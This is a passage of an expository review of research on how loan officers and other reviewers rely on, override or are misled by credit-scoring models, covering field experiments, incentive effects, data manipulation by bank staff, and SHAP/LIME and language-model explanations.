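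Von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to such a model, using diseases instead of loans. Lay participants read a list of symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. They worked with one AI trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and another trained on about 90% dengue cases. The researchers had told participants that dengue was very rare, and chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

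Participants relied on the two AIs differently, even though both were right equally often. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched 55% of the time with the balanced AI and only 12% of the time with the other. They seem to have noticed that the second AI kept diagnosing dengue, and stopped following its advice even when it was correct. It still influenced them. As they worked with it, they diagnosed dengue more often, even before seeing its advice on a patient.

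Some of the apparent under-reliance may have been good reasoning. The researchers had told participants that dengue is very rare in Europe, but about a third of the cases with the balanced AI were dengue, and the share was higher with the other AI. Participants who correctly used this information to reject a dengue diagnosis could therefore lose marks.

A credit model that overestimates the risk of default might likewise lead loan officers to dismiss its warnings while gradually becoming more suspicious of applicants in general. This is a guess, since no one has tested it with loan files.

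### Would loan officers do better?

Most of this evidence comes from people who did not lend money for a living, so it may not apply to loan officers, who have training, know the local economy and may have met the applicant. Green and Chen accept that experiments on Mechanical Turk are "no substitute" for studying people at work.

Green and Chen nevertheless give reasons to expect professionals to behave similarly. They cite research in which financial professionals were even more averse to losses than lay people, and reacted more strongly to cues that made them think about risk. Experience did not weaken the effect of these cues. This research supports Green and Chen's finding that a risk estimate makes people cautious. It is less relevant to whether officers can spot a model's mistakes, which depends on what they know about borrowers.

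Experience may also make people more sceptical of a model, whether or not it is accurate. Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, said in W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025) that experienced people and experts in a field tend to distrust AI because they cannot see how it reaches its results. Such distrust would protect a lender from an inaccurate model, but it would also reduce the benefit of using an accurate one.

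Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) included banking professionals in a European experiment on human oversight, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes loan evaluators who disagreed with an algorithm more often when its reasons seemed inconsistent. Their disagreements in those cases were much more likely to improve the decision. These evaluators did better than Green and Chen's participants, perhaps because they could see a sign that something was wrong.

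Professionals can also adjust to a model's overall accuracy if someone tells them it, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. A loan officer who isn't told has to infer the accuracy from defaults, which may come months or years after the decision.

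## When loan officers overrule the score, do they improve the decision?

Unlike most participants in the loan experiments, lenders' staff often have information about a borrower that the model lacks. Their bonuses, targets and colleagues also give them other reasons to depart from a score. Two studies of working lenders have tried to measure whether these departures improve results. One gave some lenders more freedom to depart from a model, and the other estimated what each loan would have earned under terms set by an AI.

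### A slider for suppliers

A supplier that delivers goods and lets the customer pay later is in effect making a loan, called trade credit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, describe a randomised experiment with 428 such suppliers. All used Credit2B, a platform that pools suppliers' payment records and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each customer will pay on time. The platform turns the estimate into a score and a recommended credit line, the most the supplier should let the customer owe. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, so its staff could hardly study each one by hand.

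Before the experiment, some suppliers required staff to keep to the recommended credit line, while others let them depart from it slightly or with a senior manager's approval. Many staff also had to file Credit2B's report with each loan. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended line, and moving it also changed the figure in the report, so the filing requirement no longer kept staff from departing from the recommendation. The instructions were to move the slider if staff had their own information about the customer.

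The platform did not save the slider's position, so Costello and colleagues measured the gap between the actual loan and the recommended line, as a share of the recommended line. Before the experiment, the gap averaged about half. It then grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among the others, or about $18,000 on a recommended line of $100,000.

Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and moved money from the safest customers towards those with lower scores. Some of these changes probably reflected real knowledge. In the previous year, suppliers had written comments about 18% of the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model, compared with 6% of the rest. In one comment, a supplier passed on a rumour that a customer had lost its largest buyer.

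### Where the freedom helped

Costello and colleagues followed the loans for two months. The share of loans that became overdue fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors. Their customers' scores from Experian, a credit bureau that does not use Credit2B's lending data, rose 2.8 points more on a scale of 0 to 100.

Nearly all the improvement came from private companies without an account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For these customers, late payment fell 18% more with the slider. For private companies with an account, the difference was under 5% and could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already captures much of what a supplier might know about a more visible company.

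The slider seems to have done harm where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Late payment there rose by 25% relative to suppliers without the slider, although the evidence for this is weak. Slightly more loans went to debt collectors, and Credit2B's own scores for these customers fell by 1.2 points. Experian's scores also fell, but that drop could be due to chance.

Late payment fell by 13% overall, but by only 5% where there was little competition, and it rose by 25% where there was a lot. These figures do not fit together well, because an overall change should normally lie between the changes in its two parts. Chance, or differences in which suppliers appear in each group, must explain the mismatch, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

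More late payment may also be worth accepting in return for more sales. Sales orders grew much faster for suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues put the difference at 68%, but they measured orders on a logarithmic scale, where a coefficient of 0.68 means that orders nearly doubled. Given the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from about 4% to more than 270%. The data also do not show whether the extra orders came from the customers that suppliers were competing for.

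A supplier earns its money from the goods, which changes the cutoff. Suppose goods that sell for 100 cost 70 to produce. The supplier gains 30 if the customer pays and loses 70 if not, so by the earlier formula it should accept any risk below 30 / (30 + 70), or 30%. A customer with a 25% chance of default brings an expected profit of 22.5 − 17.5 = 5. The bank in the earlier examples would refuse this customer because its cutoff is 16.7%. The model estimates only whether customers will pay on time, so an employee may agree with its estimate and still have a good reason to raise the credit line.

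Suppliers without the slider also departed from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more freedom with less and does not show how the model would have done alone. Two months is also a short time for judging credit decisions, and Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

### The same loan on two sets of terms

The Chinese small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied has made loan decisions in three ways. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI decided alone from 2021. The company brought officers back in mid-2023 because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more, and because it wanted to reach customers for whom soft information mattered.

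The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve the loan and on what amount, interest rate and term. It suggests an amount and a rate even when it recommends refusal. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, officers set a higher limit than the AI suggested (162,000 yuan instead of 127,000), a lower interest rate (14.5% instead of 18.2%) and a longer term (about 25 months instead of 17).

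The company knows what each loan earned on the officer's terms, but Chen and colleagues had to estimate what it would have earned on the AI's terms. In one case the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it within the year, which earned the company 5,933 yuan. They assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule at the AI's interest rate, earning the company 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount drawn. Where the AI recommended refusal, they assume the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate.

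On this measure, officers added an average of 0.21% of the amount drawn, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that officers' changes raised profit on 57% of the loans and lowered it on the other 43%.

Whether officers added value depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the extra money they lent. The example assumes that the 50,000 yuan the AI would not have lent earns nothing. If the company had lent it to another borrower on the same terms, the AI's profit would have been 2 × 3,491 = 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would fall from +2.44% to −1.05%. The same happens if the borrower needed exactly 100,000 yuan and would have drawn all of it under the AI's limit. Across all the loans, officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended and earned 9% more profit, which is a good result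 if the company has money to spare but a poor one if it has to turn away other borrowers.

The method also assumes that a larger loan is no more likely to go unpaid than a smaller one. This is hard to check with the data, because the company rarely lost the money it had lent. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may pressure late borrowers by contacting their relatives and business partners. On the other hand, the method may overstate the AI's performance by assuming that every borrower would have accepted its higher interest rate. Some would probably have gone to another lender, and the company would have earned nothing from them.

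### What the approved loans leave out

Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on applicants it refuses, so the study covers only approved loans. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison. Officers rarely refuse anyone the AI would approve, so nearly all the missing applicants are people both the AI and the officer turned down.

The argument justifies the comparison of profits. But the study still cannot detect automation bias in refusals, because nobody knows how many of the applicants rejected by both the loan officer and the score would have repaid.

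### When officers' changes paid

Chen and colleagues examined when officers contributed more or less. The table compares loans with and without a given feature. The figures are percentage points of the amount drawn, so −1.00 means the officer contributed 1,000 yuan less on a loan of 100,000 yuan.

| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| officer noted that the family would help repay | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
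| officer noted the prospects of the business | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| officer was behind on approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| officer approved the loan in a peak hour | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
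| officer approved the loan around a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The first two rows measure soft information, which Chen and colleagues found in officers' written comments. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Officers also contributed more when they explained a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash (+0.44), and when their comments were unusually long (+0.37). This suggests that what they learned in the interview was useful. But an officer who doubles a loan has more to justify than one who leaves it unchanged, and in this study larger loans nearly always look more profitable. Some officers may therefore have written long comments because they had increased the loan, rather than increasing it because of what they had learned.

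Officers did worse with borrowers from their own province. If a shared background had mainly given them useful knowledge, they should have done better, so favouritism seems more likely. Officers also contributed 0.70 points less when they had approved fewer loans than usual by that point in the day. The company showed everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room.

The last two rows, on peak hours and holidays, fit Campbell's finding that American loan officers used soft information badly when they were busy or a holiday was near. All these effects are small compared with how much officers' contributions varied from loan to loan. Chen and colleagues could explain only about 3% of that variation, even when they combined all the effects with the month, the industry and the individual officer.

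### Aversion, care or competition?

Chen and colleagues inferred algorithm aversion from two signs, because nobody asked the officers how they felt about the AI on each loan. The first is that the borrower already had loans from other lenders, which a tag on the officer's screen showed. Such cases are complicated, so a system that can process thousands of variables should have an advantage. Officers who changed the AI's terms as readily in these cases as in others would seem to be ignoring that advantage. The second is that the officer asked for documents, such as a business licence or financial statements, that the AI had already processed.

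At least one officer did hold this attitude, telling the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model". But the first sign describes the borrower, not the officer. It shows that officers' changes helped less on these loans, which would also be true if officers respected the AI but were worse at judging complicated debts. By Guo and colleagues' rational standard, officers should have followed the AI more often in such cases, so failing to do so would be under-reliance whatever the reason.

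Competition could also explain the result. A borrower with several lenders can easily go elsewhere, so officers may cut the interest rate, as Chen and colleagues mention. A lower rate counts against the officer in their calculation because they assume the borrower would have paid the AI's rate. An officer who saved a profitable loan by matching a rival's offer would then appear to have lost the company money.

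Asking for documents is also ambiguous, because the officer may distrust the AI or may have noticed that the applicant's story does not match the file. Officers asked for documents less often when they had a referral or something to note about the family or the business, so they may have relied on paperwork when they learned little from the interview. This would explain why the effect shrank from −0.48 to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant once Chen and colleagues accounted for the other features. They also suggest that officers may change the AI's terms to demonstrate their value and keep their jobs. Fear of losing their jobs would be reasonable, since the company had once replaced its loan officers with an AI.

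### A new way of evaluating officers

Until mid-2024, officers received a salary and a bonus, and the company did not formally consider whether their loans went well. From 1 July, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and to the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

Soft information became more valuable after the change, as the last two columns of the table show. The loss on borrowers from the officer's own province shrank from 1.57 points to 0.31. Officers who had to answer for defaults apparently listened more carefully and did fewer favours. But being behind on approvals did more damage than before, perhaps because the number of loans still counted for half of the evaluation.

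The two supposed signs of aversion were also associated with larger losses, as were peak hours and holidays. Chen and colleagues conclude that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on the quality of their loans, and that careful decisions tired them more. Someone accountable for a loan might well trust their own judgment over a machine's. But the figures measure profit, not whether officers departed from the AI's recommendations more often or by larger amounts.

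The bonus may explain part of the result even without any change in attitude. It penalized defaults but did not reward profit, so an officer who responded by reducing the size of loans to doubtful borrowers would have followed the new rules and still contributed less by this measure.

The comparison between the two halves of the year has other weaknesses. The new policy applied to all the officers at once, so there is no comparison group. The company also separated the loan department from sales at around the same time. Chen and colleagues had to leave out loans with money still outstanding, which probably removed more of the longer loans from the second half. The changes for business prospects, requests for documents and holidays were not significant at the 5% level.

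### Changing the facts until the loan passes

A lender might try to avoid these problems by forbidding overrides. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes a large European bank that forbade them for consumer loans. Officers typed in the applicant's details, and the system calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than the cutoff, the system refused the loan and the officer could not overrule it. But the officer could change the details and ask for a new rating.

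One officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12 and the cutoff was 11, so the system refused it. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and lowered the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and it failed again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and granted the loan.

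Officers had a clear motive, because their bonus could reach a quarter of their salary and depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked them against each other at least once a week. Its official records kept only the last attempt for each application. Most officers did not know that a separate risk management system stored every attempt.

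Berg and colleagues used that system to study 242,011 applications from 2008 to 2010. When the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 at the start of 2009, applications that first received a 12 got 0.83 more attempts on average, while those with a first rating between 1 and 11 got about as many as before. Honest corrections of typing errors probably don't explain the increase, because such errors should not depend on where the bank sets its cutoff.

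Among loans that only just passed the old cutoff, 12.2% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those with one or two. Two rating classes further from the cutoff, where officers had no need to change anything, the difference was only half a percentage point. The first rating predicted default, but the improvement from the first rating to the last did not. If officers had been correcting the file with real knowledge of the customer, the last rating should have predicted default better than the first.

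Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate in the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with weak results manipulated more towards the end of the year.

These officers needed only an idea of which details would change the rating, not an opinion about whether it was accurate, so their behavior showed neither reliance on the system nor aversion to it. The bank's official records would still look like complete reliance or even automation bias, because they would show officers agreeing with the system on every loan they granted. Someone who saw all the attempts might suspect algorithm aversion instead.

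The ban on overrides probably made the problem harder to see. An officer who believed that a refused customer would repay had no honest way to say so, and had to alter the file like everybody else. If the bank had allowed overrides and recorded the reasons, it could at least have compared the performance of those loans with that of the rest.

### How pay changes a person's judgment

Volume bonuses also affect officers who are free to use their judgment. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a bank that moved some of its loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. These officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. Their recommendations had more influence on which loans the bank approved but contained no more information than before.

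A second person can help if that person has a different job. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studies a bank where a risk manager had to approve any mortgage that looked risky on hard information. Berg compared 75,000 applications on either side of the threshold for this approval and found that the risk managers' involvement reduced defaults by more than half, though this does not show how many good applicants the risk managers turned away. Skitka's pairs of students, by contrast, made about as many errors as students working alone, perhaps because both members of a pair had the same task.

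*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found that loan officers at banks that lend to small businesses proposed inflated ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected this and partly reversed it. So a credit officer who lowers a rating may be correcting the loan officer's exaggeration rather than disagreeing with the model behind the rating.

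Giving loan officers more authority can improve their risk ratings. In 2002 and 2003, many Chinese banks let individual officers make more of the lending decisions. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) reports that one such bank's internal risk ratings predicted loan outcomes better after the reform. Officers may put more effort into a rating when the decision is theirs.

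### Can a model copy the managers?

If bank staff adjust scores in a predictable way, a second model might learn to make the adjustments for them. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, tested this with 37,449 ratings of business borrowers at a large US bank. A points-based scorecard first produced a rating from 1 (safest) to 15. A manager then reviewed the file and could raise or lower the rating.

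The managers changed many ratings, usually towards higher risk. Of the borrowers that the scorecard rated 9, they left 7,671 unchanged and moved 3,133 to a riskier 10 or 11 and 1,304 to a safer 7 or 8. The bank evaluated these managers on how much risk it took. Other employees found the borrowers and were evaluated on the number of deals. The managers therefore had reason to be strict even with a good scorecard, so their changes don't necessarily show that they distrusted it.

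Harding and Vasconcelos trained several models to predict the manager's final rating from the scorecard's rating and the rest of the file. The best were right more than 95% of the time. For borrowers with a scorecard rating of 9, always predicting "no change" would have been right only about 63% of the time, so the models learned a good deal about what managers do. Part of their success may come from repeated data on the same borrowers, since the average borrower appears more than eight times.

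The models relied mostly on financial figures, which a better scorecard could have handled without managers. They also used soft information, such as how a company's management had responded to a crisis, but only after bank staff had graded it. The models could therefore reproduce the last step of the manager's work, but not the judgment that produced the grades.

A model that copies managers accurately will also copy their mistakes. Ratings varied with the individual manager as well as the borrower, so some borrowers probably got a worse rating because of who reviewed them. Harding and Vasconcelos chose not to test whether the adjustments made the ratings more accurate. The data contain only 359 defaults, and the bank often renegotiated a troubled loan before it defaulted.

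## Do explanations help reviewers to spot a wrong score?

A loan officer who sees only a number or a colour cannot tell why the applicant received it. Lenders can add software that shows which facts about an applicant raised or lowered the estimated risk. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) reports that financial institutions commonly use two methods for this, SHAP and LIME, and that both produce mainly numbers. These explanations may help an officer find a mistake in the score, but they may also make a wrong score more convincing.

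### How software explains a score

Suppose a model estimates the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and one applicant's at 26%. The explanation might attribute 7 of the 16 extra percentage points to the applicant's debts and 9 to an unpaid bill. Software often shows these figures as bars, red for facts that count against the applicant and green for facts in their favour.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the model would estimate a risk of 14% if given the debts but not the bill, and 16% if given the bill but not the debts. Adding the bill first raises the estimate by 6 points (from 10% to 16%), and adding it second raises it by 12 (from 14% to 26%). SHAP assigns the bill the average, 9 points. The debts add 4 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, so SHAP assigns them 7. When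 there are more facts, the software estimates the average over all possible orders.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and records the model's estimate for each. It then finds a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces these estimates, giving most influence to the copies closest to the real file. The weights show how much each fact matters for this applicant. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) point out in *Expl(AI)ned* that the two methods can give slightly different figures for the same case.

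Now suppose the unpaid bill belongs to someone else with the same name, and a letter in the file proves it. The explanation tells the officer that the bill had a large effect on the score, so the letter is important. But the officer cannot simply subtract 9 points. That would give 17%, just above the cutoff of 16.7%, and the lender would still refuse. If the model knew nothing about the bill, its estimate would be 14%, and a clean payment record would probably lower it further, so the lender should approve. Subtraction goes wrong here because the debts and the bill raise the risk more together than separately, and SHAP splits that extra risk between them. The officer should correct the file and have the model calculate a new score. (A dishonest officer could use the explanation too. At the European bank where officers altered applications until they passed, it would have shown them which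 details to change.)

Explanations are probably most useful for finding errors in the data. If someone typed an income of €190 instead of €1,900, a long red bar next to "income" would draw attention to it. But if the model gives a fact the wrong weight, perhaps because it was trained on borrowers from better economic times, the explanation looks no different from any other. An officer can see that a steady job lowered the estimate by 3 points, but not whether it should have lowered it by only 1.

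### Reasons that do not fit the recommendation

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment on whether explanations help people who evaluate loan applications. These evaluators, mentioned earlier, disagreed with an algorithm more often when its reasons seemed inconsistent. They first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

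In all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Wang and colleagues counted both correct approvals and correct refusals. Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, no group of lay people did as well as the model.

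"Self-contradiction" helped them find these cases. This meant that the algorithm's reasons conflicted with each other or with its recommendation. Suppose the average risk is 10%. A steady job lowers an applicant's risk by 3 percentage points and savings lower it by 2, but twelve minor facts each raise it by 1, so the system estimates 17% and recommends refusal. If the screen shows only the two largest effects, the evaluator sees two reasons to approve the loan and a recommendation to refuse it.

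The recommendation in this example may be right, and the algorithm has not malfunctioned. But the case is worth checking again, because some facts support the recommendation, others count against it, and the estimate is close to the cutoff. An algorithm may also contradict itself because it has picked up a pattern that does not apply to the applicant. In the experiment, self-contradiction made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did.

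Evaluators who weighed the facts differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often, but this did not improve the joint decisions. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, according to Lu.

Suppose, for example, that an algorithm is right about 85 of 100 applications. Ten of its recommendations come with reasons that do not fit, and 6 of those ten are wrong. An evaluator who overrides all ten corrects 6 mistakes and makes 4 new ones, which raises the number of correct decisions to 87. If the evaluator also overrides 20 of the other 90 at random, about 2 of these overrides will correct a mistake and 18 will create one, so the number of correct decisions falls to about 71. Evaluators have to be more selective when the algorithm is more accurate.

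Lu said that showing evaluators the reasons for a score made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. Evaluators and the model working together also wrongly rejected fewer applicants, without significantly increasing bad approvals. This is good for applicants, but the lender's gain is less certain. If a default costs as much as five repaid loans earn, a small increase in bad approvals could cancel the profit from several additional good borrowers.

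In many banks, staff see the score before they assess the application themselves. This may make them less likely to notice when the algorithm's reasons are odd, because they have no decision of their own to compare with its recommendation.

### Something to compare the reasons with

*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of this and related research, reports that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made working with it more beneficial when they had rich information, but less beneficial when they had limited information.

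This is probably because evaluators need other facts to check a reason against. Suppose the system refuses an applicant because of a sudden drop in income. An evaluator who can see several years of account records may notice that the income drops every winter and recovers in spring, as it would for someone who runs a beach café. An evaluator who sees only the latest figure cannot test the reason, and may accept or reject it based on how sensible it sounds.

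*1 + 1 > 2* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information evaluators had, whether they worked with the machine, and whether they saw explanations. Evaluators who had only a large volume of information, or only explanations, did not improve on the machine's own decisions. Evaluators with both achieved a significantly lower default rate than the machine alone.

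Lu and Zhang report more accurate predictions as well as a lower default rate. The accuracy matters because a lender can also lower its default rate by adopting a stricter cutoff, without judging applicants any better. They attribute the improvement to what they call active rethinking, in which the explanation drew evaluators' attention to a fact they had not considered, and the evaluators then connected it with other facts they had overlooked. In the café's case, the explanation "drop in income" might prompt an evaluator to look at the dates of earlier drops.

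In a summary for practitioners, Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine. They argue that people can contribute most where an applicant's characteristics do not form a consistent pattern. The common practice, by contrast, is to send applications near the cutoff to a person. An applicant can be near the cutoff because every fact is average, which leaves a reviewer little to rethink. Another can be far above it because of one alarming fact that does not fit the rest of the file.

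Explanations combined with rich information also narrowed the gap between men and women. This does not necessarily mean more loans for women, because in another study of microlending, Lu and other colleagues found that human evaluators favoured female applicants, partly because of what they believed about women's repayment and partly out of preference. Removing either bias made lending fairer and more profitable.

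The results of the two experiments differ on one point. Wang and colleagues found that people and the algorithm did better together in all four conditions, while Lu and Zhang found a benefit over the machine only when evaluators had both extensive information and explanations. This may be because they used different measures. Wang and colleagues counted both correct approvals and correct rejections, so an evaluator who approves good applicants the algorithm would have wrongly rejected improves that count without lowering the default rate.

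It is also unclear how independent the two results are. Lu and Zhang worked on both papers, the same Chinese research grant supported both, and the designs overlap. *The Power of Disagreement* cites *1 + 1 > 2* as a separate paper, but the two experiments may still have shared evaluators or loan applications. Until somebody repeats the work with another lender, it is safer to count the two results as a single line of evidence.

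### What explanations teach

Each explanation covers one applicant, but a reviewer who reads hundreds of them also learns how the model scores applicants in general. Bauer and colleagues studied this in an online experiment with 607 lay people. Each participant received 10 units of money and could either keep them or invest them with a borrower. Those who invested ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

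Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and whether the person had older siblings. They judged ten borrowers alone, then twenty with predictions from an AI that used the same ten traits and was right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants also saw LIME explanations. Finally, everyone judged the first ten borrowers again without the AI. During these decisions, they got no feedback on who had repaid.

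While the explanations were on the screen, participants weighed borrowers' traits more like the AI did. Competitiveness was the AI's strongest sign that a borrower would not repay, and explanations increased the weight participants gave it by 240%. Participants had at first relied most on agreeableness, which the AI hardly used, and explanations reduced the weight they gave it by 45%.

Participants also followed the AI less often when its predictions came with explanations. In an earlier version of the paper, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) report that people overrode 27.8% of predictions that had explanations and 22.6% of those that did not. Both groups thought the AI was right about 71% of the time, so the explanations had not lowered their estimate of its accuracy. Bauer and colleagues interpret the additional overrides as a sign that explanations can reduce automation bias.

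Less blind agreement is an advantage only if people override incorrect predictions. These participants had no information that the AI lacked, so they had little basis for choosing which predictions to override. If they had chosen at random, overriding 22.6% of an AI's predictions would have reduced accuracy from about 70% to 61%, and overriding 27.8% would have reduced it to 59%.

When the AI was gone, people kept only part of what they had learned from the explanations. They continued to give more weight to competitiveness and patience, which they had already considered relevant. But they went back to relying on agreeableness, although the explanations had shown twenty times that the AI made little use of it. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports an existing belief and discount information that contradicts it. People who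 saw only predictions did not change their judgment in any lasting way.

Trust also made a difference. In the earlier version, participants who thought the AI was right at least 75% of the time changed their beliefs in line with its explanations, while the others changed theirs very little. Even the trusting participants kept their belief in agreeableness.

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz tested whether experts react similarly by asking 153 people from the German property industry to estimate apartment prices. Some received an AI's estimates with SHAP explanations of how a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters affected the price. The experts showed the same confirmation bias. What they learned also influenced their estimates for an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a different housing market.

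Loan officers might do something similar. Suppose an officer already thinks that people who change jobs often are unreliable. Explanations that list job changes as a risk will strengthen that view, and the officer may apply it to self-employed applicants, for whom the model found no such pattern. Explanations that contradict the officer's other beliefs may have no lasting effect. An officer who comes to judge borrowers as the model does will also disagree with its scores less often, including when an independent opinion would have caught a mistake.

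Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations could strengthen prejudice in this way. In the 2021 version of their paper, explanations led participants to give more weight to a borrower's gender, which the AI used in its predictions. The researchers do not interpret the gender result in the 2023 version, because the two groups may already have differed in how they used gender before they saw the AI. The experiment therefore gives some reason for concern about models that use a sensitive characteristic, but the evidence is weak. Lu and Zhang found a smaller gender gap with explanations, at least when evaluators had plenty of other information.

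### Looking at the wrong thing

Explanations can also distract people. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, describe a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service who used a machine-learning model. They argue that when an explanation conflicts with what a person believes about one fact, that fact can attract so much attention that the person neglects other relevant information. For example, a loan officer might be so puzzled that the model counts a long tenancy against an applicant that they overlook a forged payslip.

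*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (2022), which also reports a field experiment, traces part of the problem to the way people read such lists. A model relies on facts that tend to go together with default, but people take the list as an account of causes. Their own ideas about what causes default then affect the decision, even if those ideas have nothing to do with the model's accuracy.

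Other experiments that Bauer and colleagues cite found more direct harm. In Bussone and colleagues' study of medical decision aids, very detailed explanations increased trust but could also lead to over-reliance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people shown how a model used each fact could be worse at noticing its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Explanations may also be unreliable. Some methods give noticeably different reasons after a tiny change in the data, and a developer could exploit this to make a biased model look harmless.

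These results are compatible with the benefits that Wang and colleagues found. Their evaluators gained from explanations when they had enough information to check them, and disagreed mainly when the reasons looked wrong. A reviewer who is merely impressed by a detailed explanation will accept a wrong score more readily.

A much simpler explanation might avoid some of this. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people forecast demand with an algorithm's help and sometimes had information it lacked. People tended to take the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's whether or not they had extra information, so they followed the algorithm too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it was not. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used helped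 them to distinguish the two situations.

Suppose a loan officer always averages the score with their own estimate. The score puts one applicant's risk at 26% because of a bill that is not theirs, and the officer, having read the letter, thinks 12% is right. The average is 19%, so the lender wrongly refuses the loan. The next applicant gets the same two estimates, but the officer's 12% is based on the same facts that the model used. The average is again 19%, although the officer should probably have accepted something close to 26%. A list of the model's inputs would show the officer that the letter is new information in the first case and that there is none in the second. It would also make the double counting described earlier less likely.

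### Explanations written by language models

Lenders could also use a language model to turn the figures into sentences, which a reviewer can at least compare with the figures. They could instead ask the model to assess the applicant and write down its reasons, but it may then produce plausible reasons that had little to do with its estimate.

AlMarri (2025) examines this second use with public data on loan defaults, comparing the facts that language models rely on with those used by conventional credit models, and the reasons the language models write with a SHAP analysis of their predictions. This tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The study does not involve human reviewers, so even perfect agreement would not show that the explanations help anyone to catch a wrong score.

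In the experiment by He and colleagues described earlier, an assistant based on GPT-4 made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice. But there is still little direct evidence on how professional reviewers respond to a credit memo written by a language model.

Fluent text may hide the sign that helped Wang and colleagues' evaluators most. Two green bars next to a refusal look odd, but a language model can turn them into "despite steady employment and some savings, the overall profile suggests elevated risk", which sounds reasonable enough that the reviewer has no reason to pause. No experiment has yet compared bars with text, so this remains a guess, but a lender could test it cheaply by putting known errors into old files.

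Language models also affect the information that a reviewer would use to check the score. Lu and colleagues had 59 professional evaluators assess 1,000 microloan applications, and varied the share written with a language model's help from 0% to 75%. At 15% to 30%, evaluators made better decisions about qualified borrowers, and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that they revealed less about the applicants. Evaluators then made less effort and became more reluctant to approve loans, and the lender's results got worse.

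## Can the way a score is shown or used reduce both kinds of error?

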